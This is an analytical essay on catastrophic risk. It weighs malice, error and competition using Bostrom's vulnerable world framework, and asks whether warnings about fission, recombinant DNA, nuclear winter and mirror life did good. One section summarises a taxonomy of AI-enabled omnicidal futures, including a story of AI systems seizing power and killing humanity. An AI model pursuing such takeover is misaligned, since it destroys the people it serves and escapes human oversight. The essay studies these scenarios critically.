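
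## Malice, error or competition?

A laboratory leak, a false missile warning or a race in which every competitor behaves sensibly could start a catastrophe that nobody wants. But cruel and fanatical rulers caused many of the largest death tolls in history, and some researchers think malice deserves more attention than it gets. This disagreement matters in practice because keeping cruel people out of office and improving equipment address largely different risks.

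### Malevolent people in power

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, make the fullest case for worrying about malice. They are concerned less with people who would press a doomsday button than with people who seek power and abuse it. By malevolence they mean a high level of at least some of four overlapping traits, which psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

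- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, with no interest in whether it is right.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration.
- Psychopathy: callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, without guilt or empathy.
- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

Althaus and Baumann's main cases of malevolent leaders are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned on former friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had the executions of the 1944 assassination plotters filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film again and again. Althaus and Baumann suspect that such people are over-represented among leaders, because they crave power and have few scruples about how they get it. Once in office, they would be more willing to take risks,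 make threats and ignore warnings. The worst case would be a dictator with technology advanced enough to make his rule worldwide and permanent.

Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers is fairly weak. Their most useful comparison is between Stalin and two later Soviet leaders, Khrushchev and Gorbachev, who broadly shared his ideology but did far less harm. But both inherited a state that had already industrialised, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Stalin's character.

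Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests of malevolence that a clever candidate cannot fool, for use on heads of government and chief executives. Questionnaires would not be enough, because the most dangerous people lie well and control their impulses. Interviews with former colleagues would be harder to manipulate. Investigators already question the friends, neighbours and former spouses of people who apply for top-secret security clearance. Brain scans might one day be even harder to manipulate than interviews. Althaus and Baumann also discuss selecting embryos against malevolent traits, but think it would be premature to campaign for this, partly because a regime could use the same methods to breed out rebelliousness.

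Even a good test would make many mistakes, because highly malevolent people are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and that a test detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would catch nine dangerous candidates and reject about 50 harmless ones. Rejecting those 50 may be justified to fill a very powerful job safely. A worse problem is that governments could use the test to brand their opponents as psychopaths. Soviet psychiatrists did something similar when they confined healthy dissidents in hospitals.

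Screening also probably would not have stopped all three dictators. Stalin and Mao rose through revolutionary parties that would not have accepted an outside examiner. Screening might have stopped Hitler, because President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor and could have refused.

### Fanatical beliefs

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* extends this argument from leaders' personalities to the beliefs they share with their followers. It defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Unlike malevolent people, who are usually selfish, fanatics may be sincere enough to die for their cause.

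The essay names fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion, a self-proclaimed messiah's holy war in China that killed more than 20 million people. It attributes the other two, King Leopold's rule in the Congo and the First World War, mainly to greed and to competition between states, respectively. By its count, fanatical actors caused 69 per cent of all deaths from mass violence in the period.

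These figures cannot show that a catastrophe needs malice, because they cover only intentional mass killing, not accidental famines and pandemics. The essay defends this choice by arguing that intentions will matter more as technology gives people greater control over the world. That forecast may be true, but it does not come from the data.

The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward shows how hard it can be to separate malice, error and competition. It killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. Mao had meant to raise production. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and the state took grain based on their false figures. When the defence minister criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it. Error and competition did much to start the famine, and it grew worse because nobody could safely contradict Mao.

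An Indonesian sociologist raised a different objection in the forum thread *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, arguing that confident, mainstream worldviews that seem rational can be as dangerous as open zealotry. The example was Indonesia's anti-communist purges of 1965–66, which Western governments encouraged and which killed between 500,000 and 1 million people. One of the essay's authors replied that the killings violated liberal principles and were driven by fanatical anti-communism. Another commenter pointed out that Marxists make the same excuse for communist regimes. The objection is strong, because if committing a massacre is enough to make someone a fanatic, the claim that fanatics commit most massacres is circular.

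### Bostrom's four vulnerabilities

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) puts malice, error and competition into one framework. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no world body can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

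Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. Today, 15 per cent would be more than 1.2 billion people. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable.

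His Type-1 vulnerability, "easy nukes", depends on malice. If anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal, hundreds of the world's billions of people would probably do it, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. A weapon that is harder to make could be just as dangerous if it did more damage. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb, but civilisation probably would not survive if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions.

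"Safe first strike", or Type-2a, depends on the incentives of a few powerful actors. During the Cold War, missile submarines made retaliation almost certain. Bostrom imagines that both sides could have tracked those submarines, so that whoever attacked first would have survived largely unharmed. In an invented example, a country would suffer a harm of 100 if it were attacked first and 10 if it attacked first. Its leaders would do better to attack whenever they thought the other side was more than 10 per cent likely to do so. The other side could make the same calculation, which would give each more reason to fear the other. If retaliation raised the harm from attacking first to 90, the threshold would rise to 90 per cent.

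"Worse global warming", or Type-2b, depends on the incentives of a great many people. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary emissions might warm the Earth by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C, yet no single driver or factory would make a noticeable difference. Suppose an action would ruin civilisation if half the world's population took it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent of annual income might be enough to tempt that many people to take it.

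In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, or Type-0, ignorance causes the catastrophe. A physics experiment might start a process that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could contain a hidden mistake. Cooperation would not help, because everyone would agree to go ahead.

Bostrom applies this last condition strictly. He imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They might still have tested the bomb for fear that Hitler would get one first. A fire would then have been an accident, but competition would have explained why they took the risk. The nuclear false alarms had a similar mixture of causes. In 1980 a faulty chip caused a false warning of incoming missiles,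 but bomber crews were waiting to start their engines only because of the rivalry between the superpowers.

### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would do much about easy nukes. If the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from one to 10,000, with every order of magnitude equally likely, then halving the number of willing attackers would prevent the devastation in only about 7.5 per cent of cases. Bostrom himself estimates a 5 or 10 per cent reduction in risk.

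He argues that a general solution would need policing good enough to stop almost every attacker and global governance strong enough to bind every state. To illustrate the policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software monitors the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Governments would need time to build it, so they might act too late if they waited for a clear danger.

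The most serious objection is that a surveillance system able to stop every attacker could also help a malevolent leader stop every dissident. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) points out that AI surveillance could stabilise a repressive regime, which would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. Even democracies with strong legal traditions often fail to protect people's rights from their own surveillance programmes.

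World government has a similar weakness because, as Bostrom concedes, a bad ideology could capture it. Stronger policing at home could also make wars between states worse. The bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

Other critics doubt that the danger is great enough to justify such measures. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want a global catastrophe and that continued technological progress is not inevitable. The first argument is strongest if a lone attacker could not succeed. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making scenarios like easy nukes more likely and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

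Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon outright. He says his hypothesis is one reason for stronger policing and governance, but does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts this in an exchange with a reader, but still maintains that the narrower claim is wrong.

### Intent in AI disasters

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts imagined disasters in which AI helps to kill everyone or almost everyone. The categories depend on whether anyone's intent to kill led to the deaths and, if so, whether a state, an institution, individuals or an AI held that intent. The paper includes one story for each of the five categories.

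In the unintentional story, robots gain legal rights and become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farms because they are more profitable, and most people starve. Some of the killing is still deliberate, because machines kill violent protesters "as pests".

In the story about states, governments programme drone fleets to respond automatically when a rival crosses a line. Each response triggers another until the war kills nearly everyone. In the story about institutions, a robotics company fighting governments releases a pathogen and tries to bargain with a vaccine only it has. In the story about individuals, terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until they have removed its likely points of failure. In the last story, AI systems take power and eventually use people's bodies as raw material.

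Among the human actors, only the terrorists set out to kill everybody. Critch and Tsimerman still count the drone war as intentional because they borrow the rule of "transferred intent" from homicide law. They classify all the deaths as intentional if someone means to kill a few people and ends up killing almost everyone. Bostrom's framework would explain the same war by incentives. The taxonomy's four intentional categories are therefore not evidence that malice is the main danger, and Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities for any of them.

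They also avoid proposing remedies. Any remedy would require someone to have the power to prevent such a disaster, and they considered the question of who should have that power too political for their paper.

### Remedies and their conflicts

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening leaders and key staff | Malice | Few people control the technology | Decent leaders may still face dangerous incentives |
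| Fail-safes | Error | Designers can foresee the failure | The person in charge may want the harm |
| Treaties between rivals | Competition | There are few rivals and cheating is visible | Individuals and secret programmes can escape them |
| Limiting who holds a technology | Malice or error among many actors | It needs rare materials or machines | The remaining holders gain power |

Screening and limits on access can support each other. A new biological technique might at first require a specialised laboratory, and Bostrom thinks screening the staff could reduce the risk for a few years, until the technique became easy enough for other people to use. FJehn likewise suggests closer scrutiny of people already inside powerful institutions. But limiting a technology to a few people also makes their positions more attractive to those whom screening is supposed to keep out.

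Fail-safes often conflict with the pressure to compete. A nuclear arsenal must work whenever a legitimate leader orders an attack and never at any other time. Extra keys and delays make an accident less likely, but a government that fears a first strike may see them as a weakness. Rivals might therefore accept slower procedures only after an agreement makes a surprise attack less likely. Extra checks can also give more people access, and any of them could misuse it.

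The hardest conflict is between confronting a malevolent rival and reassuring a frightened one, because leaders have to choose before they can be sure which sort they face. Chamberlain trusted Hitler's promises for too long, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention. These cases are good reasons not to rely on a treaty without strong verification. But if a government builds more weapons because it wrongly thinks its rival is malevolent, the rival may take this as proof of hostile intent and do the same. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this spiral in 1976.

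### Evidence that could separate the causes

People can cause severe worldwide harm without intending to, as oil producers and their customers have done by warming the planet. It is harder to tell whether malice, error or competition accounts for most of the remaining risk.

If malice matters most, the danger should change when leaders change. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, whom Althaus and Baumann cite, tested a related idea in 2005 by studying leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes. They found that economic growth often changed after these deaths, mainly in autocracies. Individual leaders therefore seem to matter most in the countries least likely to let anyone screen them for malice. But the study measured growth, and there have been too few global catastrophes to test them in the same way.

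If competition matters most, the danger should persist when leaders change and fall when incentives change. American nuclear war plans remained enormous under several presidents who disliked them, which fits the first prediction. The second is supported by DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs, which followed a treaty that would also bind its competitors. However, new evidence of ozone loss had just appeared, so DuPont may have kept making CFCs until then partly out of ignorance.

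If error matters most, dangerous incidents should also occur under well-meaning leaders and in calm periods. The Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 and the laboratory accidents fit this prediction. But even if accidents happen at a steady rate, they are more likely to lead to disaster when rivals are frightened, because frightened rivals are more likely to act on a false alarm.

The end of the nuclear arms race has more than one possible explanation. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide peaked in 1986, a year after Gorbachev took power, when the technology and the rivalry had hardly changed. Althaus and Baumann include him among the autocrats with more benevolent personalities, and his role is some of the best evidence that a leader's character can reduce a global danger. But the Soviet economy was struggling, so any leader would have had a reason to spend less on weapons.

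## Do warnings do more good than harm?

A warning can reduce the risk of an accidental catastrophe, because people who might cause one by mistake usually want to know about the danger. But the same information can help someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. Warnings can also encourage competition, as Einstein's letter to Roosevelt did.

### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard's campaign to keep nuclear research from Germany failed in 1939 and largely succeeded a year later. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs both attempts from letters and interviews.

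In February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission, and said he would send a cable if they agreed on a plan. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered the idea with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the Paris team assumed that Szilard had given up, and in March it published its first important result.

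Szilard then won more support. Fermi still disagreed, but he accepted the majority view of a small meeting and asked a journal to delay the Columbia papers. Physicists in Washington and two leading British physicists promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the plan to Paris. Under the plan, scientists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would wait to print them.

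Joliot-Curie's team replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late. An American news service had wrongly reported that a Washington team had already made the Paris discovery, so it no longer seemed to be a secret. The team also doubted that everyone would keep quiet, and feared losing the credit and money it needed to develop nuclear power. It published a second result on 22 April, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

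By 1940, the war had changed people's minds. Fermi lost his temper at the idea of withholding a measurement that pointed to a cheap way of building a reactor, but a senior colleague persuaded him not to publish it. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and chose a method that needed a very scarce material. That summer, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee of physicists was withholding sensitive work more than a year before the United States entered the war.

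Weart thinks publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Weart is right to hedge, because Germany's project had other problems, including modest funding. The silence also tipped off the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov to the American project, but Soviet spies were reporting on it too, so Stalin would probably have found out anyway.

### The unilateralist's curse

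In April 1939, most of the physicists Szilard's group approached were willing to wait, but one team's refusal was enough to end the plan. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this is likely to happen even when everyone means well. The highest bidder in an auction tends to be someone who has overestimated the item's value. Similarly, when any one of several people can release a secret, the person who does so tends to be the one who has most underestimated the harm.

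Suppose that N people know something that would do more harm than good if it became public. Each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe to publish, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep quiet is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one publishes is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each person has a 5 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 40 per cent with ten people and 92 per cent with 50, although nobody has become more careless.

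The formula exaggerates the problem when people make the same mistakes. If ten colleagues all rely on one report, they may all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of publication could stay close to 5 per cent. The formula also assumes that everyone cares only about the common good. Joliot-Curie had credit and funding at stake, and motives like these make publication more likely.

It can also be hard to identify who let a secret out. Bostrom et al. credit Joseph Rotblat with starting Britain's bomb project by confiding in colleagues after war broke out. But in Weart's account, another physicist, George Thomson, had decided to warn the British government months earlier, after reading the Paris results.

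### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence first. If they still disagreed, they could vote and accept the result without changing their minds, as Fermi did. If they could not consult each other, each could publish only if most of the others would probably approve.

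Voting greatly reduces the chance of error in the example. If ten people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging the danger, the chance that a majority gets it wrong is about three in a million. But requiring everyone to agree would block many useful warnings. If each of the ten had a 5 per cent chance of being too cautious about a useful warning, at least one would block it about 40 per cent of the time.

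The main objection is that the principle would silence lone people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done well if people had always followed it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them.

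They reply that people may remember the rebels who succeeded and forget those who did harm. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included outsiders, many of whom might have wanted to know what the papers contained. This reconciles the example with the principle but makes the principle weaker, because someone who can choose which group to consult can usually find one that agrees. Deference works worst when the people who share a secret also benefit from keeping it, as officials who had misled the public about Vietnam did.

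Deferring to the majority of one's colleagues does not always lead to more caution. When Szilard proposed secrecy to British physicists in 1935, they thought his chain reaction unworkable and found secrecy alien. He would have lost a vote then, though he might have won one four years later.

### The Asilomar meeting, 1975

Biologists have shown that a group can voluntarily pause risky research. In July 1974, a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The committee feared that some of the altered microbes might be dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The US government issued its own rules in 1976 and later relaxed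 them as evidence grew that most of the research was safer than feared.

The warning did little harm. Most of the delayed work restarted within a year or two, and by 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria. But nobody can show that the moratorium prevented an accident, and the experiments may have been safe all along.

The biologists also had an easier task than Szilard. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders mostly knew each other, and no war was approaching. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so Asilomar is evidence about preventing mistakes by people who want to be careful. It did nothing to restrain the Soviet weapons programme, which was expanding at the time.

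### The nuclear winter warnings, 1983

The scientists who warned about nuclear winter wanted as much attention as possible. The astronomer Carl Sagan described their findings in *Parade*, a mass-circulation magazine, on 30 October 1983, nearly eight weeks before the research paper appeared in *Science*. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) drew critical attention to this order. Sagan (1983) himself wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than other claims.

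Some scientists with no reason to help the peace movement supported the warning. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) describes an internal study from August 1983 by the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. The study estimated that a superpower war could cool continental areas by up to 30 °C, though it stressed the uncertainties. Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder, wanted to refute the theory but accepted that nobody had ruled it out.

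In February 1985, President Reagan mentioned nuclear winter to the *New York Times* and said that a nuclear war might "wipe out the earth as we know it". Mikhail Gorbachev told Salon in 2000 that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) quote both men in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* and conclude that the theory helped to end the arms race.

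Robock and several co-authors worked on the theory themselves, so they are judging their own influence. The timing fits, because the number of warheads peaked in 1986. Gorbachev's statement came more than a decade later, but according to Smithsonian Magazine he had already mentioned Sagan's influence to Reagan in 1988, when he had less reason to reshape his account. Still, he also had economic reasons to cut weapons. The theory's influence on earlier Soviet leaders is harder to judge. US intelligence acknowledged in a December 1984 report, reproduced in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, that it did not know their private views.

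People drew different policy conclusions from the warning. In 1985 the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible but treated it as another reason to continue with deterrence and missile defence. Robock and colleagues go too far when they attribute the non-use of nuclear weapons to widespread awareness of nuclear winter, because no state used them between 1945 and 1983 either, when hardly anyone had heard of nuclear winter.

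The warning about nuclear winter is unlikely to have helped an attacker. Only governments had enough weapons to cause one, and the theory gave them reason to expect that a large attack would starve their own people. The greater risk was to scientists' credibility. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* argues that the models have predicted poorly, because smoke from the oil fires of the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as expected and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared faster than expected. Robock and colleagues cite recent forest fires as support for the models, because those fires did put smoke into the stratosphere.

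Palladium lists nuclear winter among a century of failed predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, from bombing in the 1930s to overpopulation and pollution. That record is a fair reason to be sceptical of the next prediction. But Palladium credits industry with solving problems such as air pollution and CFCs, when governments had required companies to act on both after scientists raised the alarm. When a predicted disaster does not happen, the prediction may have been wrong, or people may have acted on it.

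### The mirror life warning, 2024

Mirror organisms, none of which exists, would be built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and Belkaid, 2024), recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders say they would not support such work.

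Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had been working towards creating them. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota gave up her own attempt to build a mirror cell after studying the risks. According to Common Dreams, she said the purpose of the paper was "to start a global conversation". Two of the others wrote in Think Global Health that the creation of mirror bacteria was 10 to 30 years away. Mark Davis, another co-author, told Stanford University (2024) that thinking about the danger now could prevent it completely.

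The scientists who warned about mirror life had a strong case for publishing because the people most likely to build it were well-meaning researchers who did not know the danger. Laboratories had already named a mirror cell as a goal, so silence would not have hidden the idea. The group also could not have privately contacted everyone who might try to build one over the next 30 years.

Scientists have responded well so far. Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the title. Researchers and policy specialists have held follow-up conferences, including one in Singapore in September 2026, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

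There is less evidence that funders have changed their rules. kz24.news also reports that *The Economist* was still urging countries to agree not to fund mirror organisms, which suggests they had not yet agreed. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to decide which research to restrict. Some mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recommends rules that would still allow that work. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, was still explaining the basic facts to officials in November.

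The warning could also attract someone who wants a weapon. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a RAND report, which says that someone might pursue mirror life because they believe it would make a controllable weapon. RAND nevertheless thinks that secrecy would not work, because many countries have the necessary skills and materials, and that it would be destabilising, because governments would suspect each other. But RAND does not favour publishing everything, and its project on the possible routes to mirror life aims to limit information hazards.

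Nobody can yet say whether the warning worked, because no mirror organism would have appeared by now even without it. The danger may also be smaller than the scientists fear. British government advisers have noted that a mirror bacterium might be less able to infect ordinary cells, kz24.news reports.

### Rules for disclosing a danger

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that openness and secrecy can both backfire. They suggest more useful questions than which is better in general.

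Someone deciding whether to publish a dangerous finding can first ask who already knows it. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated states, they have probably found the information or soon will, so publishing mainly helps everyone else. If there are many unskilled attackers, even an easy discovery can be worth withholding, because most of them would never make it on their own. Publishing one piece of the information needed for an attack is most dangerous when that piece is the hardest to find.

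Whether a warning does more good than harm also depends on who gains more from the knowledge. Nobody can withdraw a finding once it is published, and it may become more dangerous later, when equipment is cheaper. Lewis and colleagues therefore treat uncertainty about the danger as a reason for caution.

It also matters whether defenders can act on the information. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antidotes apparently could not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence. This made it harder for others to develop a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antidote worked, which meant the secrecy had prolonged a false alarm.

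The table applies these questions to the four warnings.

| Case | Who already knew | Who gained more | What defenders could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | A few research teams | Governments that might want a bomb | Little, except build one first |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | The scientists using the technique | Laboratories trying to avoid accidents | Pause, then add precautions |
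| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Few people, including some government scientists | The public and cautious leaders | Reduce arsenals |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Scientists knew the goal, but few knew the danger | Scientists and funders for now, possibly attackers later | Stop before anyone can build it |

The answers support secrecy only for fission. They also explain why it can be sensible to warn of a general danger but not to describe in detail how to cause it.

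Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to think about these questions before starting an experiment. A public argument over whether to suppress a finding can draw attention to it, as the H5N1 dispute did. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* says that people who find a weakness in biological safeguards should take as few steps as possible towards a real hazard when demonstrating the weakness. They can usually explain the problem without making anything dangerous.

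### Missing evidence on both sides

Nobody knows how many disasters warnings have prevented or how many they have caused, so the two totals can't be compared. The ozone warnings are the clearest success because scientists could measure the damage and watch it slow after governments acted. Scientists can't make that comparison when a warning stops a danger before it appears, because there is no damage to measure.

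Harm from warnings is just as hard to count. Al-Zawahiri's memo survived because a reporter happened to buy the computer that held it. Most attackers leave no record of where they got an idea, or of the weapons they never thought of. Even a ban can draw interest to a weapon. Lewis and colleagues cite evidence that the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on using biological weapons persuaded Japan that Western powers thought such weapons were useful. Japan then developed and used them.

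The least visible cases are those in which researchers successfully kept a dangerous result secret. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who destroyed their virus stocks after an alarming result and published nothing. If the stories are true, outsiders cannot know how many such results there were, or whether another laboratory later repeated the mistake because nobody had warned it.

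Without a reliable count, the decision to publish a warning depends on who is likely to cause the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that well-meaning scientists have a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by mistake, and that the chance of someone causing one on purpose is 1 per cent. A warning that halved the first risk and doubled the second would reduce the total from about 5 to about 4 per cent. If the starting figures were swapped, the same warning would raise the total to about 8.5 per cent. Mirror life seems closer to the first case today, because only skilled scientists with substantial funding could attempt it. If the work becomes easy enough for many more people to try, the risk of deliberate harm could grow relative to the risk of a mistake.
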